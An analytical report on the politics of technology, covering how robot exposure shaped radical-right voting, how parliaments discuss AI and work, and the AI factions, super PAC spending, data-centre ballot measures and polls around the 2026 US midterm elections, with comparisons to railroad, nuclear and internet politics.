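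Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, applied this to 13 countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that more exposed people voted more for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where the three worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th. That is a large difference, since average support was about 5 per cent. The result held after they adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and worry about social status. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. These signs of distress disappeared in regional averages because robots produced winners and losers in the same places.

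Gallego and Kurer regard the link between losing out to technology and voting for the populist right as well established, because researchers have found it in many countries and with different measures. But the worst-off are not the ones who move to the populist right. One study found the effect among people who were "just about managing" but not among those already in difficulty. Another found that routine workers who stayed in threatened jobs were the most likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to stop voting. A party opposed to robots would therefore lose some of the people with the most reason to support it.

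Some studies found that workers at risk of automation favoured more redistribution, while others found no link. Most did not find that these workers wanted a universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Generous early retirement and strong job protection do not seem to keep them from supporting populist parties, although only one careful comparative study has tested this.

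### The ordinary winners

New technology at work also benefits many voters. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, used British surveys that interviewed the same people every year, covering 61,071 people between 1997 and 2017. They calculated the value of computers, software and communications equipment per worker in each industry, then looked at how a person's pay and politics changed as that figure rose while the person stayed in the same industry. The table gives the effect of an extra £1,000 of this technology per worker.

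| Highest qualification | Hourly pay after tax | Support for the Conservatives | Support for the governing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | +35p | +0.6 points | +1.5 points |
| A levels (exams at about 18) | +5p | +0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| GCSEs (exams at about 16) | No clear change | No clear change | +0.7 points |
| None | –19p | –0.6 points | No clear change |

The first two groups and other people with higher qualifications made up 61 per cent of the sample in 2015, while the clear losers made up about 20 per cent. Gallego and colleagues call the larger group "ordinary winners" and argue that they stabilise the political system. The yearly effects are small, because £1,000 is more than the typical change within an industry, but they can add up.

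The results come mainly from the years after May 2010, when the Conservatives led the government. Under Labour, winners had reason both to reward the government and to prefer a party friendlier to business, and their support did not clearly move either way. The evidence that winners back whoever is in power therefore comes largely from one party's time in office. The study also measures computers, which spread through the whole economy, whereas more than 90 per cent of British robots were in manufacturing. It follows people who stayed in work, so it probably understates the anger of those who did not.

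People who benefit from a technology can also change a region's politics by moving there, as migrants to American wheat counties did in the railroad era. Gallego and Kurer describe German research which found that regions with more robots or computers lost routine jobs but gained more jobs in services and skilled work. People in those growing occupations tend to hold progressive views, so the net effect may have favoured the newer left-wing parties.

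### Why no party campaigned against robots

Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. He promised to bring back factory and mining jobs that machines had taken, which would have meant restricting machines, but few voters can have drawn that conclusion. Gallego and Kurer quote the economist Dani Rodrik's remark that populists do not campaign against automation, even though, in his view, it had destroyed more American factory jobs than trade had. Anelli and colleagues do mention nationalist proposals to tax companies that install robots. But digital technology as a whole was a minor subject in party manifestos, and most parties that discussed it wanted to speed it up.

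One explanation is that voters cannot easily see what robots have done. Automation is gradual, whereas a trade agreement or the arrival of refugees is an event. Blaming foreigners may also hurt a worker's pride less than admitting that a machine does the job better, and it suggests a simple remedy, such as a tariff or a border fence. Retraining is slower and less attractive. Experiments give this explanation some support. In one, people who heard about workers losing jobs to technology became more supportive of trade barriers. In another, participants chose to dismiss more immigrants when layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

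Many of the people affected blamed machines, however. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were jobless but able to work, 35 per cent said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they were out of work, and 32 per cent mentioned jobs going overseas. So ignorance of the cause cannot be the whole explanation. Organisations usually turn such opinions into demands, but in this case nobody did.

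In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggested that the decline of trade unions partly explains why the reaction to automation took a right-wing form. Anelli and his co-authors later examined union membership in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Membership fell more in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to others. This shows that robots weakened unions, but not that weaker unions moved voters to the right.

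Strong unions did not necessarily fight robots either. More than 70 per cent of the robots the federation counts are in the car industry, which has strong unions in many countries. Gallego and Kurer describe a study of the United States in which routine workers in heavily unionised industries and regions kept their pay, while the number of such jobs fell faster than elsewhere. If unions generally bargained like this, the best-organised workers had a reason to accept robots, and the harm fell on people who had not yet joined them.

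The parties' existing commitments probably mattered most. Radical-right parties had already won over small-business owners, who liked low taxes, and workers, who liked their position on immigration. A campaign to stop employers from buying machines would have divided the two groups. Left-wing parties had moved towards the centre on economics and gained educated professionals, many of whom benefit from new technology. Their promises of compensation also became less believable after the financial crisis, when governments had little money. Anelli and colleagues found that the left gained no votes from exposure to robots and that the mainstream left lost some. Another study, however, found routine workers more likely to vote for the mainstream left as well as the populist right.

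The Farmers' Alliance gave the Populists members and local meetings before they formed a party, though the Populists never won over industrial workers. Workers displaced by robots had no similar organization, and the parties that wanted their votes were already campaigning on other issues.

### AI at work in 33 parliaments

Politicians began arguing about AI before its effects on jobs were clear, which was not the case with robots, and this difference could matter to coalitions. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Africa, the United States and much of Europe. They used plenary debates from the lower or only house and left out procedural remarks.

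They first searched for words connected with AI and automation in each language and found 19,411 speeches. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. It labelled each one by whether the speaker described a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted done. The model received the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. A person also coded 538 of the speeches, and agreed with the model on whether a speech concerned AI and work 97.8 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 85.8 per cent on a second set of 190 speeches, chosen because they were hard to classify. Agreement on the finer labels was good but not perfect.

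Speakers proposed four kinds of response.

| Response | What it includes | Share of mentions | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms, infrastructure, public AI programmes | 55.2% | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media |
| Training | Reskilling, schools, research talent | 20.6% | Retraining employees |
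| Compensation | Unemployment benefits, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% | Income support |

Political economists had generally expected parties to argue over how to compensate the losers from technological change. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties actually disagree over whether governments should speed up adoption or put conditions on it. The small share for compensation may understate how much parties disagree about it, because a party can call for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI.

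The share of responses favouring restriction is also a poor measure of how many politicians want to protect jobs. Copyright and the media made up 36 per cent of those responses. Safeguards against job losses made up 27 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all responses. Likewise, about 15 per cent of what speakers said about threats concerned the danger of falling behind in the AI economy, and politicians who worry about that will probably want more AI.

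The party families discussed AI and work about equally often but said very different things. Many speeches mentioned both a threat and an opportunity, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| Party family | How it describes AI at work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten, an opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulation and restriction |
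| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between restriction and enablement |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement, by a modest lead |
| Christian democrats, liberals and conservatives | An opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Much like the mainstream right, with slightly more talk of threats | Enablement |

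Speeches from 2025 illustrate these positions. Germany's Left party argued for public rules on how employers use AI. Britain's Labour accepted that AI would displace workers and offered free training. Canada's Liberals promised that public investment would create well-paid jobs, while its New Democrats wanted better unemployment insurance for people who lost their jobs to AI.

The radical right has won the votes of many people harmed by industrial robots, yet its members of parliament speak about AI much as conservatives do. Chueri and Törnberg think talk of national competition fits its existing language better than talk of workplace regulation. In their data, the clearest demand for limits on AI comes from the radical left, which is usually much smaller than the social democrats. The gap between the radical right's voters and its politicians may not last. If AI takes office jobs as well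 as factory jobs, as Gallego and Kurer thought possible in 2022, many of those affected will be educated people with different politics from displaced factory workers.

These findings rest on a small share of speeches. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Even in 2026, only about one speech in 175 dealt with AI and work. Parties that say so little about a subject can easily change their position, as American Democrats did on railroad regulation between 1874 and 1886. Speeches also leave out committee work and private lobbying, and they are not laws. Taiwan and Singapore discussed the subject most, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

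Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. The difference remained after they controlled for country, year and party family, although party family mattered more than being in government. They do not claim that taking office changes a party's position, but ministers are held responsible for economic growth and often buy AI for public services, so a party that demands limits in opposition may ask for fewer in government. The French Socialists, for example, asked for fewer limits on nuclear reactors after they took office in 1981.

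## The sides in American AI politics and the 2026 midterm elections

Nobody organised against industrial robots, but by 2026 Americans had formed rival organisations to fight over AI, several with millions of dollars to spend on elections. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were their first national test. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the candidates AI investors backed in close races lost. Voters went against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. It is much less clear whether AI caused any of the Democrats' gains.

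### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people fighting over AI policy into six groups. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a non-profit connected with Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, so the classification comes from the Democratic side. It is useful because it separates people whom trackers of campaign money group together as "pro-safety". Much of that money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

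| Faction | Main aims | Election money | Organisations and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology right | Fast development, with one light national law instead of state laws | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future, Alliance for a Better Future, the Trump White House |
| AI safety | Binding rules now for companies building the most advanced models | Staff of Anthropic and other AI companies; crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | Public First, You Can Push Back |
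| AI ethics | Remedies for harm from existing systems, such as bias and surveillance | None | Civil-rights groups and some progressives |
| AI populists | Less control over AI for its owners | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together, Senator Bernie Sanders |
| MAGA populists | Protection of workers, children and towns from large technology companies | None | Humans First, Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley |
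| Pragmatists | Bills that can pass | None | Legislators in both parties |

The label "technology right" fits the donors better than the candidates they chose. Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Its supporters argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

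People in the safety faction think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many come from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their money. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Open Philanthropy was at first very sceptical of AI safety, and in 2012 one of its founders wrote a harsh critique of a leading institute in the field.

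AI populists also want regulation, but they object mainly to who controls AI. If the government took over the leading laboratories, a populist who distrusts billionaires might be satisfied, but a safety researcher would still ask whether anyone could control the models.

Populists in Donald Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement share many of the left's complaints. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says they worry about lost jobs, the power of a small elite and the effects on families. They would limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data centres, but they are vaguer about jobs, because protecting workers from employers is an awkward subject for Republicans. Their influence on the president seems small. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in Humans First had access to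 the White House.

Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that their coalition includes both wealthy technology donors and MAGA voters, and that turning against AI would alienate many of the donors. Democrats can more easily accuse Republicans of selling out workers than Republicans can turn against AI.

### From the state-law moratorium to the defence bill

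The first big test came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban would have been a form of *preemption*, the use of national law to override state law. The House passed the bill with the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

That vote made opposition to preemption look broader than it was. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that by late November the ban was back and Republicans were openly divided. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a prominent MAGA congresswoman from Georgia, insisted that states must keep the right to regulate AI. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession.

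The White House tried to add the ban to the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI laws. In March 2026, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order favoured economic elites over populist consumer protection, even though Trump's party had won power by promising populism.

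States kept passing AI laws. California's law on advanced models took effect in January 2026, New York passed its RAISE Act, and Illinois became the first state to require annual independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, calls these laws a blueprint for Congress in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). In the summer of 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for advanced AI and also contains language preempting state laws. So the parties' negotiators had begun to argue about what national rules the public would get in return for overriding state laws, as well as whether to override them.

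### Employees, populists and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Like the nuclear scientists who challenged the Atomic Energy Commission, these critics knew the technology from their own work, and many still worked for the companies they wanted the government to restrain.

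Figures from the left and right also began to appear together. On 15 September Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both took part in the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, won loud applause when he called for a ban on AI that humans cannot control. Casar and Sanders were preparing a bill against *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people.

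The speeches by members of Congress also showed how much they disagreed about what to do. The opponents of SOPA had only needed to agree that one bill was bad. Sanders and Bannon both opposed the AI companies, but appearing at the same conference did not commit them to supporting the same bill. Casar also sought allies on the right on surveillance, an issue on which progressives and libertarians had worked together before.

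Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

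*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. The charge is plausible. Audits and evaluators, like age checks, would burden small companies most, and a compulsory wait would make it harder for rivals to overtake the leaders. The charge is a version of Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists.

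But Amodei's rules would restrict Anthropic as well, and more than 1,100 employees had asked for something similar when many of them stood to gain from faster growth. A benefit to Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the company's fears are insincere. Sacks has a commercial interest too, because he runs a venture capital firm. Executives of the firm are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

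### Money from companies, investors and employees

The AI industry paid for both sides of the election campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The report describes this as one industry buying influence as cryptocurrency companies did. That description fits the donors' methods, but they disagreed about policy.

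Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million. The rival Public First network began a few months later. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Amodei gave $1 million himself.

Employees also disagreed with the heads of their companies. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million in part because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and had seen how his industry influenced candidates in 2024, donated to the safety side. He told Curi he got involved because politicians might otherwise be afraid to speak.

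Leading the Future raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), yet its side, the technology right, spent less on candidates than safety and populist PACs did. Gage counts $27.9 million against $44.4 million, using a tracker run by the AI policy publication Transformer. Another tracker, used by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, compared with Gage's $72.3 million. These counts leave out most issue advertising, which Leading the Future's non-profit arm also paid for, and the network still had just over $20 million in November.

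Contrary to what Olson's theory would predict, investors did not easily outspend people worried about a danger to everyone, because the safety side had its own small group of rich donors.

### The Bores primary

In November 2025, the PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Josh Vlasto, the PAC's spokesman, called Bores a tool of the effective altruists. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores at first, because he was not yet a front-runner and could campaign as the industry's enemy.

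By June 2026 Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

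The networks then spent much less. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told him the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future described its leftover money as preparation for 2028.

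### What the PACs won and lost

The table lists the main candidates whom each network supported or opposed, except those in safe seats. The results come from Gage's guide and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate) and Aaron Flint (R, Montana) | Both lost |
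| | For Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa) and Roger Marshall (Kansas), all Republicans running for the Senate | All lost |
| Public First | For Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All won |
| | For Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer | All lost |
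| | For Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) | Won |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Republicans Jon Husted, Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Husted, Flint, Jay Feely and Laurie Buckhout (all R), and Jimmy Gomez (D, California) | All five lost |

Every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican went to the Democrat. Ricketts faced an independent, and Gomez lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. A donor who backed Democrats without considering AI would have done as well as the populist PACs and better than Public First, which deliberately supported both parties.

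The populists' record of 11 wins from 11 attempts is less impressive than it looks. Husted was on both lists, so the 11 attempts involved ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each Republican had an even chance of losing, independently of the others, all nine would lose about once in 500 elections. If each had a 90 per cent chance of losing because of the national mood, all nine would lose almost four times in ten. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

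Gomez's defeat is the only one that a swing to the Democrats cannot explain. But a challenger from the left may have beaten him for many other reasons. Guardrails Alliance also annoyed some Democrats, who thought attacking members of their own party might help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

Safe seats create the opposite problem, because a PAC can raise its win rate by funding candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. A newsletter reported that Fairshake had a success rate of roughly 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

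### How many competitive races did Leading the Future enter?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer editor Hashim counts only one competitive race, the South Carolina Senate election. Gage counts three, adding Flint's in Montana and Buckhout's in North Carolina, and says the network lost every competitive race it entered.

The best count for general-election spending is two. White lists the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending, whereas Stan includes $590,428 for Flint when describing general-election spending. Leading the Future had also backed Feely and Gomez at some stage, and both lost. Gage lists Moskowitz's victory separately from the network's wins in safe seats. If his race was competitive, the network did not lose every competitive race.

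The amount spent on Graham is also uncertain. Stan puts it at $4.8 million, White at nearly $4.1 million, and Gage at $3.2 million, based on official filings. White's figure covers Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election, so perhaps only part of it was a bet on a close race. Hashim also says people had long considered South Carolina, among other states, unwinnable for Democrats, so Leading the Future may have thought it was paying for another safe seat.

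Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won. The nickname linked Graham to Trump and the industry, so the industry's support may have lost her some votes. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that night, so Andrews's victory doesn't require an explanation specific to her race.

### The data centre measures

The local ballot measures give better evidence about data centres, because people voted on the subject itself. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) breaks down the 41 measures, which were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a new review requirement for data centres and other developments.

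Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on large technology companies that wanted tax breaks. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in such places. This fits the wide opposition to local data centres that Gallup found.

These 41 places are not a random sample, because towns are more likely to hold a vote when residents are already angry. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that some areas want the investment, and he opposed a national ban. Trump took a much harder line, saying that communities that refuse data centres will end up "backwards and poor" (TechRadar, *'Backwards and poor': Trump slams local pushback against AI data centers*).

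A vote against a data centre also does not show support for testing advanced models. Residents objected to electricity bills, water and noise, and people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and complained that nobody worked in them. Persily thought wider fears about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, but most of these complaints would remain if the computers inside were doing something harmless.

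### Did AI decide votes?

The dispute about the congressional elections starts from three surveys that seem to contradict each other.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

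The exit poll let people call several things major factors, while the other two polls made them weigh AI against prices, corruption and Trump. A voter worried about electricity bills could truthfully say that data centres were a major factor and that the cost of living was the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that hardly anyone would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024.

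None of the surveys measured whether AI changed anyone's vote, and many of the 56 per cent would have voted the same way without it. But a small shift can decide a close House race. If two in every 100 voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of a data centre, the margin between the candidates would move by four points.

A researcher would have to compare races to find such switching. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Semafor cited an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Dave Vorland, an analyst who has criticised Democrats' hostility to the technology industry, found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centres too,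 so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have raised the subject more often where they needed Republican votes. Without an adjustment for how each district usually votes, Vorland's comparison is weak evidence either way.

Individual races don't settle whether data centres affected the results. Aronoff (2026, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*) treats a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign that they did. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

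Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. This would suggest that supporting AI hurt Republicans only if boosters were much rarer among those who kept their seats.

The evidence therefore best supports Hashim's judgement that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. His colleague Irwin added that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger about data centres more credit for Democratic victories, and that anger may have decided a few close races. But Democrats won seats almost everywhere, including places with no local fight over data centres,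 so their victories probably had larger causes.

### Opinion on regulation and a slowdown

Support for regulating AI crosses party lines. In a national AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern about the pace was bipartisan. Although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's record on AI, few people thought either party was better at handling it.

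Transformer also polled on the question for its series on the 2028 election, which ran Trahan's essay in December 2026. It published the results under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

But "too fast" is too vague a complaint to show much about which laws people would accept. About half the people in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure such trade-offs in a December 2025 experiment. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in three ways, including whether they put safety or innovation first, so the researchers could see how much each feature changed people's choices.

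Proposals that put safety first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly equivalent to winning 56 per cent of the time against 44. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest. Across the seven countries, people on the left and the right did not differ in the kind of regulation they preferred. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. If the same is true of Americans, the voters most like members of Congress care less about putting safety first than other voters do.

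Members of Congress were also closer on AI than their campaigns suggested. Newsweek found that the average Republican and Democrat held similar positions on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In towns with ballot measures, however, supporters of both parties opposed data centres.

A proposal can fail to become law despite broad agreement among voters, as background checks at gun shows did. However, some supporters of AI regulation have money and organisations of their own.

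### Divisions among Democrats

The election gave Democrats the power to write AI bills, but they disagree about what should be in them. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split into more than its usual two camps. Progressives who follow Sanders want moratoriums on data centres, protection for workers and new taxes. Business-friendly Democrats would rather have developers sign agreements to benefit the local community, and would slow the most advanced AI instead of banning it. A third group wants to start with widely accepted rules, such as the disclosure requirements already law in California and New York, and limits on addictive features aimed at children. A fourth supports the safety lobby's demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports. Many newly elected members have no settled position.

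Some Democrats think the party has become too hostile to technology. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, summarises a paper that Vorland wrote at Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group allied with the technology industry. Vorland argues that four years of attacks on the industry failed to win back working-class voters and drove away young men who like its products. He cites polling from November 2025 in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored –2. The backlash against data centres a year later is a reason to doubt that the companies are still so popular, but it also fits Vorland's point that people may dislike an industry while liking what they buy from it.

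Trahan wants to start with catastrophic risk. Her revised FRONTIER Act would put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Hashim expected a bill of this kind to pass in early 2027, though Trump would have to sign it. Casar's ban on superintelligence goes much further, and some of the business-friendly members are unlikely to support it.

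Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. On the day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, in which case they would need four Republican votes. If five Democrats refused to support a moratorium on data centres, its sponsors would need nine Republican votes.

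## What the past cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven histories, from the railroads to industrial robots, a new technology helped some people and hurt others. Only some of the losers organised, and few of their coalitions lasted. The table compares the cases. "Coalition" means the groups that wanted to restrain the technology, except in the internet row, where it means the groups that defended the internet against new laws.

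| Case | Who gained | Who bore the cost | Businesses on each side | Began across party lines? | How long the coalition lasted | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad regulation | Railroads; towns with competing lines | Merchants and farmers in towns with one line | Railroads against river-town merchants and small oil refiners | Only from 1878; in 1874 the parties opposed each other | About ten years, to 1887 | The 1887 Act gave both sides part of what they wanted |
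| Populists | Owners of land that railroads made valuable | Indebted farmers far from markets | Silver mines against factory employers | Yes; silver split both older parties | 1892 to 1896 as an independent party | Fusion with the Democrats, then rising crop prices |
| US nuclear power | Utilities, reactor makers, construction unions | People near reactors; coal miners | Utilities and reactor makers in favour, no large industry against | Yes; both parties supported it | About 15 years from the late 1960s | Orders dried up and activists turned to nuclear weapons |
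| German nuclear power | Utilities | Winegrowers and others near planned sites | Utilities against winegrowers | Yes; two governing parties were divided | 1975 to 2023 | A party with seats in parliament and several causes |
| French nuclear power | The state utility and its workers | People near planned sites | The state utility in favour, no large industry against | Partly; the Socialists were divided | About ten years, to 1981 | The Socialists took office and kept building |
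| Internet freedom | Internet companies and users | Film and music companies and their workers | Internet companies against film, music and the Chamber of Commerce | Yes | On and off, 1993 to 2017 | The companies accepted a law that campaigners opposed |
| Robots | Firms that bought them; skilled workers | Routine workers; young people whom factories did not hire | Firms without robots lost ground but did not campaign | Parties hardly discussed it | No coalition formed | Parties sought the workers' votes on other issues |

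The next table shows how well six possible patterns fit these cases. "No test" means that the case is not evidence for or against the pattern. Robots usually get this label because nobody organised against them.

| Pattern | Railroads | Populists | US nuclear | German nuclear | French nuclear | Internet | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party issues become partisan | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No test |
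| Alliances against one bill dissolve; local grievances and organisations last | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No test |
| A split within business decides the outcome | Yes | No | No | No | No test | Partly | No test |
| Electoral rules decide whether a movement becomes a party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Accidents speed up coalitions but seldom create them | No test | No test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No test |
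| A rival concern can dissolve a coalition | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No test |

### How issues become partisan

House votes on railroads followed no clear pattern at first and later matched members' usual alignments. Poole and Rosenthal think most new issues develop this way, and they found the same pattern with the minimum wage.

Their 1993 article, however, begins with the votes of 1878. In 1874 the parties had already opposed each other on railroads, each taking the position the other later held. The issue looks cross-party in 1878 partly because the parties were switching positions.

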